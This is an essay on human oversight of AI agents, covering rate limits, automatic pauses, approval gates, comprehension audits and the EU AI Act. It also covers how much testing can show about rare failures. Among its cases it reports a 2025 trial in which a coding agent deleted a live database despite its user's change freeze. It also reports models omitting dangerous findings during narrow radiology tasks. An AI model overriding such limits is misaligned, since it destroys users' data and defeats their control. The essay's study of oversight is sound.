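Tight limits on an AI agent cap the damage it can do, but they don't correct its mistakes. People who want to slow systems down think somebody must be able to correct those mistakes, and that people can correct only what they can follow. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that to intervene, a person must understand that something needs doing and have the control to do it. The crew at Three Mile Island had the controls to save the core but did not understand what was happening to it. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) define human control to include the capacity to make informed choices soon enough to affect the result. Even an alert, well-trained operator with a stop button lacks this capacity if the system finishes before they can work out what it is doing.

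Slowing a system causes delays that people can often make up for later, but many harms are permanent. Reversibility, as Ghanem (2026) puts it in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, "converts an error into a cost". Suppose checking an action costs d in delay and labour. The action is harmful with probability p, the person catches a share c of harmful actions, and each one that gets through costs H. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth making if d is less than p × c × H. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the person catches half of them, a harm of $10 million justifies spending up to $500 on every check. If someone can undo the harm for $1,000, each check is worth at most five cents.

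This reasoning should appeal to anyone persuaded by Perrow, because it doesn't require a list of failure modes. A reviewer only needs to see that something is wrong. But the reasoning assumes that reviewers catch a reasonable share of errors, and it fails where the delay itself causes harm, as when two aircraft are on a collision course.

### Five ways to slow a system

- **Rate limits** cap how much the system can do in a given time. For example, an agent might be able to delete at most 20 files an hour.
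- **Automatic pauses** stop the system when some measurement crosses a threshold. Until then it runs at full speed.
- **Approval gates** make actions wait for a person. They can cover every action or only certain kinds.
- **Reviews of plans or batches** let a person examine many actions together, before the system carries them out or before the results take effect.
- **Simpler methods** replace a process that nobody can trace with one that a person can, which meets Bainbridge's condition on method as well as her condition on speed.

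A rate limit is useful even when nobody is watching closely. If someone checks on the agent every three hours, it can delete at most 60 files between checks.

An approval gate gives a person the most control over each action, but shows them only one action at a time. Copying a folder to a second disk, deleting the original and wiping the second disk may each look reasonable. Someone who saw the whole plan would notice that it destroys both copies, though they would still have to trust the agent to follow the approved plan.

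The list leaves out instructions to hold back because they don't slow a system that can ignore them. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The data survived because the platform had kept a snapshot. The vendor responded by separating development from live data, making it easier to restore earlier versions, and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

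### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have used automatic pauses for longer than AI developers have, and one such pause came at the turning point of the 2010 flash crash. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. The trouble started in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME).

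At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about Europe, a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target 9 per cent of recent trading volume, according to the official finding quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (Marron, 2010). Marron points out that this created a feedback loop, because the program's own selling raised the volume, which made it sell faster.

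Volume was also a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. According to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the US securities industry, the firms that had bought these contracts started selling them on. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they reduced their holdings by about 2,000 contracts but traded about 140,000. Much of this trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly, but the program's formula counted it all as volume, which allowed the program to sell more.

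The E-mini lost about 5 per cent in under five minutes. Duffy (2010), CME's chairman, told the Senate that at the end of the fall, sales of 1,100 contracts lowered the price by 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (IFM, 2011). Drum (2010) quotes the official finding that selling pressure eased and buyers' interest grew in those five seconds. Prices then stabilised and began to recover.

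In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) wrote, "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality". This is stronger evidence that the pause preceded the rebound than that it caused it. A safeguard triggered by a steep fall will often take effect near the bottom, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without it. But the program that had set off the selling was still running. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that it kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. This makes it more plausible that the pause helped by giving buyers time to return.

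Five seconds is too short for a person to diagnose anything, so the pause is evidence for slack in a tightly coupled system but little evidence about human judgement. The pause also covered only one market. The trouble moved to individual shares, where, according to SIFMA, the systems of firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had paused too. Each firm may have been prudent to stop, but together they left sellers with fewer buyers. A pause can therefore make things worse if some participants stop while others carry on.

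Regulators concluded that pauses should apply on every exchange at once. Investment Executive reported that the existing market-wide circuit breakers had not triggered on 6 May. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the SEC approved a rule in June that required every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. From 2013, regulators replaced this rule with price bands that block trades outside a set range and pause trading if the price stays at the edge.

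### Knight Capital

An exchange's pause protects the market as a whole, but a single firm can ruin itself without triggering one. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

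Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the firm moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

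When the market opened, orders with that setting activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working counter, it kept trading after the customers' orders were complete. It turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but could not quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring tool had no automatic alerts, did not display the limits for each account, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

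Staff then tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. They were alert and looking at the right account, but each minute they spent on the diagnosis cost an average of about $10 million. Engineers who can stop a system before diagnosing it have time to recover from a wrong guess.

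Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected it to the router. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they built up at a steady rate, the account passed its limit in less than a second. An automatic stop at that limit, or even at one a hundred times higher, would have prevented nearly all of the loss, and nobody would have needed to know what Power Peg was. A low limit would sometimes have stopped legitimate trading too, which may be why firms hesitate to connect one. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

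The rules already required something like this, but a legal requirement does not ensure that a firm has a safeguard that works. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers that send orders directly to exchanges to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look mistaken or are duplicated. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's compliance review concluded that the firm met the rule, but it did not consider that the router might malfunction. The year before the router failed, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

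### How a review queue grows

Approval gates avoid the risk of a badly chosen threshold, but every request has to wait for a person and for any requests ahead of it. Suppose a reviewer clears an average of 30 requests an hour. In the standard queueing model, where requests arrive independently and review times follow an exponential distribution, a request takes an average of 1 / (30 − λ) hours from arrival to decision, where λ is the average number arriving per hour.

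| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| More than 30 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

A reviewer can't save idle minutes for later, so one with little spare time takes a long while to catch up when several requests arrive together. If 40 requests arrive each hour and the reviewer can handle 30, the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After three hours, a new request has about 30 ahead of it and will wait roughly an hour.

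Managers who plan for a reviewer to be busy nearly all the time will therefore get long delays. Adding a second reviewer helps more than one might expect, because the two can share a queue. If 48 requests arrive an hour, each takes about 5.6 minutes, including the wait, when two reviewers share the queue, compared with 10 minutes when each handles 24 alone.

Reviewers can also catch up by taking less care. With 29 requests an hour, a reviewer who spends one minute on each instead of two cuts the average time from request to decision from an hour to just under two minutes. Everyone would quickly welcome the faster decisions, but the loss of quality may not show until something goes wrong.

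In the model, requests are independent, an assumption that is least true in an emergency. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left many traffic lights dark. Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a surge of requests and a backlog. By Waymo's account, the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

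Suppose, using invented figures, that Waymo's staff could answer 300 requests an hour and normally received 200. If the outage raised this to 600, the backlog would reach 150 within half an hour, and a car that sent a request then would wait half an hour for an answer. Staffing for average demand would not have helped, because a single cause made hundreds of cars send the same request.

A waiting car also blocks the traffic behind it, so the delays in this case did some harm. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution in its early days and would now adapt them to the size of its fleet. It also planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Relying less on an overloaded check is reasonable if the cars handle dark signals well, and crossing thousands of them is fair evidence that they do.

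### Checking that people still understand

Slowing a running system means making its actions wait for a person, whereas slowing AI development means taking longer to build more capable systems. A proposal from October 2026 does some of both, because it concerns the AI agents that AI companies use to build new models. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite reports by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. They argue that approving this code without understanding it is meaningless, and that its volume will overwhelm reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

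The proposed remedy is to test whether people understand the work they are responsible for. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model learns, which may have involved hundreds of agents. They study it in advance, then call in the team responsible at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes, as in a thesis defence. The team can use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably.

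A team can pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the team's work until the team can show that it understands that work. After repeated failures, the unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Individual staff face no discipline, which should make them less likely to bluff.

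Because the auditors only sample the work, the review queue does not build up in the same way. If a share f of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance of finding at least one failure in n random audits is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With f at 25 per cent, 17 audits find a failure 99 per cent of the time. With f at 5 per cent, 17 audits find one only 58 per cent of the time, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99 per cent. The method is therefore good at detecting when a company has lost track of much of its work, but it would probably miss a single dangerous change that nobody understood, unless the auditors had some reason to pick it.

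Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public code from AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output rose by 183 per cent. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for the rest. Comments per line would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before on nearly three times as much code. Comments are only a rough measure of attention. People still formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in 2024, and companies may review their private code differently.

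No company has tried comprehension audits, and their grading criteria are untested. An engineer can also understand a design thoroughly and still miss a bug in it. Adding audits to an approval gate creates a consequence for approving work one doesn't understand, which ordinary gates cannot detect.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a looser approach. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, and intervene or stop the system.

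None of this sets a speed or requires a person to approve each decision. An employer could let a system sort thousands of applications in a minute and still claim to comply, if a trained person could interpret the results and override them. The main exception is remote biometric identification, for example by face recognition, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exemptions from this for policing and border control.

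Bodkin and colleagues object that Article 14 does not specify how much overseers need to understand. The vagueness is partly justified, since one rule has to cover both hiring software and medical devices. But it leaves unclear whether overseers meet the standard if they can stop the system but rarely have time to judge whether they should. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor design can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. They propose, partly in response, adding slower oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across days or weeks of decisions and has the system changed. This can reveal a bias that no single decision would show, though it comes too late for the people already affected.

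Article 14 is not yet in force for most of the systems it covers. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed it, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts, that other EU safety laws cover. Nobody will be able to tell for some years whether the duty has changed how closely people supervise these systems.

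### Objections and replies

Slowing a system gives up some of the benefit people wanted from it. Ghanem cites a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which automated systems had to find and repair security flaws without human help. They found 54 of 63 planted flaws and repaired about two-thirds of those, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In real attacks, waiting can also help the attacker. If a computer is leaking data, disconnecting it at once may be better than asking permission first.

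Ghanem's reply is that people should make the decision earlier. Someone with the authority specifies in advance which actions the system can take at full speed and within what limits, and the organisation must be able to reverse those actions in time. A system could block a suspicious internet address by itself if the block expires automatically, but a person would have to approve changes to the code that controls logins. This division is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to the people who would trust the system, because nobody follows the fast actions as they happen.

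Competition is a harder problem, because a company that makes its agents wait may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bodkin and colleagues expect the same pressure to tempt AI companies to weaken comprehension audits, and they think the best protection is a requirement that binds all competitors. Stock markets show that this can work. The trading pauses of 2010 applied to every US exchange, so no exchange could win business by staying open. But a single regulator had authority over those exchanges, and no regulator has authority over AI companies in different countries. Even a common rule needs someone to check that firms have followed it, as Knight's failure shows.

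Companies may also remove a gate that has proved useful because it slows things down. Ghanem argues that people will drop human approval for systems that make repairs within seconds, since at that speed it is "not a safeguard but a bottleneck". He expects that checking a sample of actions afterwards would catch more errors than asking someone to approve every one, at least when there are many of them. This is a hypothesis he has not tested. Even if he is right, a later check comes too late for an action that nobody can undo.

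The most practical reply is to keep approval gates for irreversible actions and remove most of the others. If an agent makes 500 requests a day, a reviewer who clears 30 an hour would need nearly 17 hours to review them all. If only ten are irreversible, the reviewer can clear those in 20 minutes, or take an hour and spend three times as long on each. But somebody has to sort the actions correctly beforehand, and an email that looks routine can turn out to contain a customer's medical records after the agent has sent it.

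## How much testing can reveal

Sorting an agent's actions into safe and risky ones requires some knowledge of how each can go wrong, and so does trusting a new system with no track record. Developers mostly hope to get that knowledge from tests. If tests can expose the important failure modes, people can justifiably trust a system before they depend on it; otherwise, they will discover some failures only in use. Much of the disagreement is about how many tests a claim of safety requires, a question that simple arithmetic can largely answer.

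### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual standard is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value that remains is the one for which

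(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails no more than once in 100 trials. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. A single failure during the test raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

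In civil aviation, a common requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this requirement would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this requirement leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

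Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an observer already believes and updates it with the test results. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the system, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another 9,000 is one in ten. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the system must already have run for a billion without failing. An observer with strong grounds for confidence needs a shorter test, but then most of the final confidence comes from those grounds. In one of their examples, an observer who can test for only 1,000 hours has to believe in a reliability of a million hours more or less from the start.

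### Software that must almost never fail

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system that is allowed to fail on no more than one in a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure of such a system would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. These systems are so expensive that a project can rarely afford to test more than ten copies.

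Engineers also fix the faults they find, so the software improves during testing. In one experimental program, the probability of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and calculated that the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required level. The bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so finding the last of the 23 would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

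Physical structures are easier to test than software. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, so a few tests at high loads cover many lighter loads. Software has no comparable safety margin. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, so success on one input is weaker evidence that it will handle similar inputs.

Some systems are much easier to test than a flight computer, which may process ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input an hour and each test took a tenth of a second, the necessary testing would take about 32 years. A thousand computers working in parallel could now do that in 12 days. They thought few real-time systems could be tested this quickly, since a slower system usually needs longer to process each input.

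Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheaper computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. But testers must then worry more about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits something fatal, a billion successful simulations can't remove that doubt. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed numerical limit on the dependability anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

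When Littlewood and Strigini wrote their original paper, Britain's nuclear industry guidelines dealt with the problem by requiring engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support a claim that it was this reliable, and separate safety mechanisms had to provide the rest of the protection. Civil aviation authorities instead certified software based on good development practice, without requiring a figure for its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini considered this insufficient.

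Software can still be very reliable. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people knew how reliable the switches were because many copies had been in use for years, and someone deciding whether to put a new design into service doesn't have that evidence.

### Test-driving a car that rarely crashes

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover it.

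That assumes a perfect record. Measuring the death rate of imperfect cars, or showing that it is somewhat lower than that of human drivers, takes much longer:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The actual rate, to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
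| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is truly 20% lower* | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*With an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which now looks far too small, since Waymo had covered about 271 million driverless miles by June 2026. That distance is more than enough to compare injury rates, especially as Waymo reports improvements much larger than 20 per cent, and larger differences are easier to detect. But it is just short of the minimum needed to assess death rates, and that minimum applies only if nobody has died.

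Waymo also accumulated much of this evidence while carrying passengers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) includes the argument that this is acceptable because cars may improve faster on the road and save more lives overall. The risk is that a crash by an unfinished car causes a public backlash that stops the industry. Either way, people outside the company would be relying on the cars before the safety data was available.

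### Backup programs that fail together

Since nobody can test one program for thousands of years, engineers have tried to combine several less reliable ones. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on each answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, a wrong result normally requires two of them to fail together. If they fail independently, the chance of that is about three in a trillion for each input. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system running once a second would then have about a one in 100 million chance of failing each hour. Without independence, that hourly chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

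Engineers can put hardware parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, which often justifies assuming that the parts fail independently. It is harder to justify assuming that programmers make independent mistakes, because they may misunderstand a problem in the same way.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 versions on a million inputs each. Butler and Finelli report that the average version failed on 0.07 per cent of them. If all the versions had failed independently at that rate, more than one would have failed on about 170 of the million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than that, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence. Careless work does not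 adequately explain the result, because Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (1990), describe the individual versions as extremely reliable.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misrepresenting it. According to Butler and Finelli, other researchers also found in experiments that versions do not fail independently. This is good evidence against assuming independence, but a designer can't use it to determine how strongly the failures of two particular programs will be linked.

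Separately written versions of a program can fail together even if their programmers made no mistake in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, each version independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails at an overall rate of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. Two versions fail together at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, which is 100 times higher than the 0.001 × 0.001 expected if their failures were independent across all inputs. A majority vote among three versions therefore fails about 3.6 times less often than a single version, instead of about 330 times less often.

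A backup is therefore still worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* reports clear evidence that diverse versions bring some gain in reliability. But it is a mistake to multiply the versions' failure rates together, because that assumes they fail independently, and testing may not reveal the error. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that fail together once in 10 million hours. After a century of testing, the engineers would probably have seen no joint failure and might conclude that the versions were independent.

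The best backup shares as little as possible with the main system, like the Loran-C receiver on the Royal Majesty. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that cheap AI-written code has led people to experiment again with running multiple versions of a program. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than versions written by separate teams would. Knight and Leveson's result is a reason to measure this before relying on a vote among them.

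### Testing combinations

The optimists' best evidence is a 2004 study by Kuhn and colleagues, in which only a few interacting conditions had triggered each software failure. If that holds generally, testers can cover the combinations that matter, which Perrow thought nobody could check, without trying every possible state of the system.

Take a program with 20 settings, each either on or off. It has just over a million possible states. But suppose every failure depends on at most three of the settings. There are 1,140 ways to choose three settings and eight ways to set them, which makes 9,120 patterns to cover. A single test covers 1,140 of these at once. Even if the tester chooses the settings at random, 100 tests will almost always cover all 9,120 patterns:

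| Settings that interact to cause a failure | Patterns to cover | Random tests that cover them all at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 760 | 40 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 100 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 250 |
| 6 | 2,480,640 | 1,200 |

Carefully chosen tests reduce the numbers further. This is a substantial answer to the counting argument, at least for ordinary software. Knight Capital's loss, for instance, required one server with the old code and an order that used the recycled setting. A test that combined the two could have revealed the fault in an afternoon, if someone had thought to include an out-of-date server.

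To test combinations of conditions, testers must be able to list the conditions and recognise a wrong result. Records of past failures are also likely to underrepresent failures that need many conditions at once, because these take longest to occur. A study of such records can show that simple combinations cause most known failures, but it provides less evidence about a rare catastrophe.

The finding may not apply well to learned models such as those behind AI agents. Testers can list a program's 20 settings, but nobody has a complete list of the features of an ordinary English request's wording that could affect a model's answer. A model may also pass a test and then fail the same test a minute later. Combination testing works better for the conventional software around a model, because developers can list an agent's tools, permissions and network connections and test them together.

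### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can also measure variation in a model's answers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict how a model would behave across far more queries than its developers can test. Developers typically test hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

An ordinary test takes one answer to each query and marks it harmful or harmless. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model will give a harmful answer to it. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 looks safe in nearly every ordinary test. But across a million queries, even a probability of one in a million per query gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one harmful answer.

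Much of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries, and Jones and colleagues found that the failure probabilities of these queries rise in a regular way as the sample grows. Their method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in a small test, on a suitable scale, and extends it to larger samples. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under this method it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in sample size. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60.

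To test forecasts of misuse, the researchers generated queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and tried them on four of Anthropic's models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. In one set of tests with various sample sizes, the method underestimated the probability for the riskiest query 34 per cent of the time. A simpler statistical model did so 72 per cent of the time, which is worse for safety because underestimates give developers false confidence.

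A factor of ten is a wide margin, but such a forecast is much more useful than a report that 900 answers were harmless, because it can warn developers about a behaviour they have not yet observed. They still have to specify the behaviour first. A team that never thought to ask whether its agents would build a message board would have no elicitation probability to extrapolate. The misuse tests also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers often do.

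### Errors that change from one run to the next

*The Hot Mess of AI* helps to explain which failures a repeated test can expose. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the tendency to make one particular mistake, and variance, the tendency to be inconsistent:

error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. Failures due mainly to bias would look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, while those due mainly to variance would resemble industrial accidents.

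Two models might each get about ten questions wrong in a test of 100, one because it always fails the same ten and the other because it has a 10 per cent chance of failing any question. A single run gives them similar scores, but repeating the test distinguishes them. They also need different remedies. Asking the inconsistent model three times and taking the majority answer reduces its error rate from 10 to 2.8 per cent, if its errors are independent. The consistent model gains nothing from the vote, for much the same reason that N-version programs gain little on hard inputs.

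The study looks at how the balance between consistent and inconsistent errors changes as models become more capable and tasks more complex. In an artificial environment, inconsistent errors (variance) came to dominate as models grew larger, but it is uncertain how well that environment represents an agent at work. If errors do become less consistent as tasks lengthen, testers will find it harder to learn from individual failures, because fixing one mistake will do little to prevent a different one in the next run.

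Longer tasks are more likely to include a mistake, even if the chance of error at each step stays the same. An agent that makes a random mistake once in 1,000 steps will finish about 90 per cent of 100-step tasks without a mistake, but only 37 per cent of 1,000-step tasks. Success on short tests is therefore weak evidence about long tasks, unless the agent can notice and correct its own mistakes.

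### Dangers outside the assigned task

A model can also pass a test by doing exactly what the tester asked while leaving out something more important. Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases for *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*. Each included a lung nodule and another finding that could be life-threatening, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models received every case with three different instructions.

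When the instruction was to report all significant findings, the models mentioned the dangerous one almost every time. When it was to provide a detailed work-up of the nodule, they often did not:

| Model | Share of cases in which it reported the dangerous finding during a nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

None of the four models mentioned the danger when Shin told them to report only the nodule. This is hard to count as a malfunction, since they were following instructions. The ordinary work-up is more worrying because the two OpenAI models completed it but left out the danger in 69 to 75 per cent of cases, even though nobody had told them to. They would have scored well on a test that marked only their account of the nodule.

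Newer or larger models were not reliably better. In a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 never reported the dangerous finding under the narrow instructions, although many of its responses were empty and only nine pairs remained for the ordinary work-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported it in at most 9 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, reported it in 83 to 96 per cent, and usually did so even when Shin explicitly forbade safety warnings.

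Shin then gave a second model each case with the first model's report and asked it to flag any critical omission. The second model caught the dangerous finding in all 24 cases. In 24 matching cases without a hidden danger, it raised three false alerts. This is promising for such a simple check, but a hospital with thousands of harmless scans would get many false alerts.

The cases were artificial, and two language models judged the answers, with only spot-checks by Shin. The results show that the omission can happen, but not how often it would happen in a hospital. Testers can find such omissions by scoring the same case under narrow and open instructions, because a large difference reveals omissions that neither score would reveal alone. The open instruction only helps with dangers that appear in the test cases, so someone still has to think to include them.

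### When the test no longer applies

The rule of three assumes that testers draw their trials from the same mix of situations the system will face in use. Suppose an agent fails on 0.01 per cent of ordinary tasks and 5 per cent of unusual ones. If one test task in 1,000 is unusual, the agent has about a 64 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it passes them all, the developer could use the rule to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails no more than once in 1,000 tasks. But if one task in ten is unusual in actual use, the agent will fail about five times in 1,000.

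The arithmetic was correct, but it applied to the wrong mix of tasks. More tests of the same kind would have made the claim look stronger without correcting it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to work out the figure for another, because nobody could measure how demanding each environment was. Jones and colleagues' forecasts also depend on the tests matching actual use.

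The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand prompts that reword the same 50 problems provide much less evidence than 10,000 different problems. Agents that share what they learn, as those in the Hugging Face incident did, are not independent either, so testing a thousand of them does not count as a thousand separate trials.

A change to the system weakens the evidence further. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can introduce a fault of any size, and that the surest way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time. Engineers can limit the problem in conventional software by keeping parts separate and showing that a change to one cannot affect the others. Retraining a neural network, however, can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. If a developer updates a model every month and has time for 30,000 independent tests of each version, then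 passing every test supports a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, no matter how many months of testing the developer completes.

A developer's record of good releases is evidence that the next one will be good, but not very strong evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an observer who starts out with no opinion of a development method. If all n products so far have met the required standard, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successful releases, the chance that the next one falls short is still one in 12. An observer with other good reasons to trust the developer could reasonably be more confident, and one who knew that the latest release was unlike the others should be less confident.

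### What would settle the disagreement

Developers could settle much of the dispute over fairly common failures by making predictions. Before each release, a developer would publish the failure modes it had tested for and how often it expected each to occur in use. Outside investigators would then compare that list with the failures people reported. A higher rate than expected would suggest a poor forecast or an unrepresentative test. A serious failure missing from the list would be evidence for Perrow's view.

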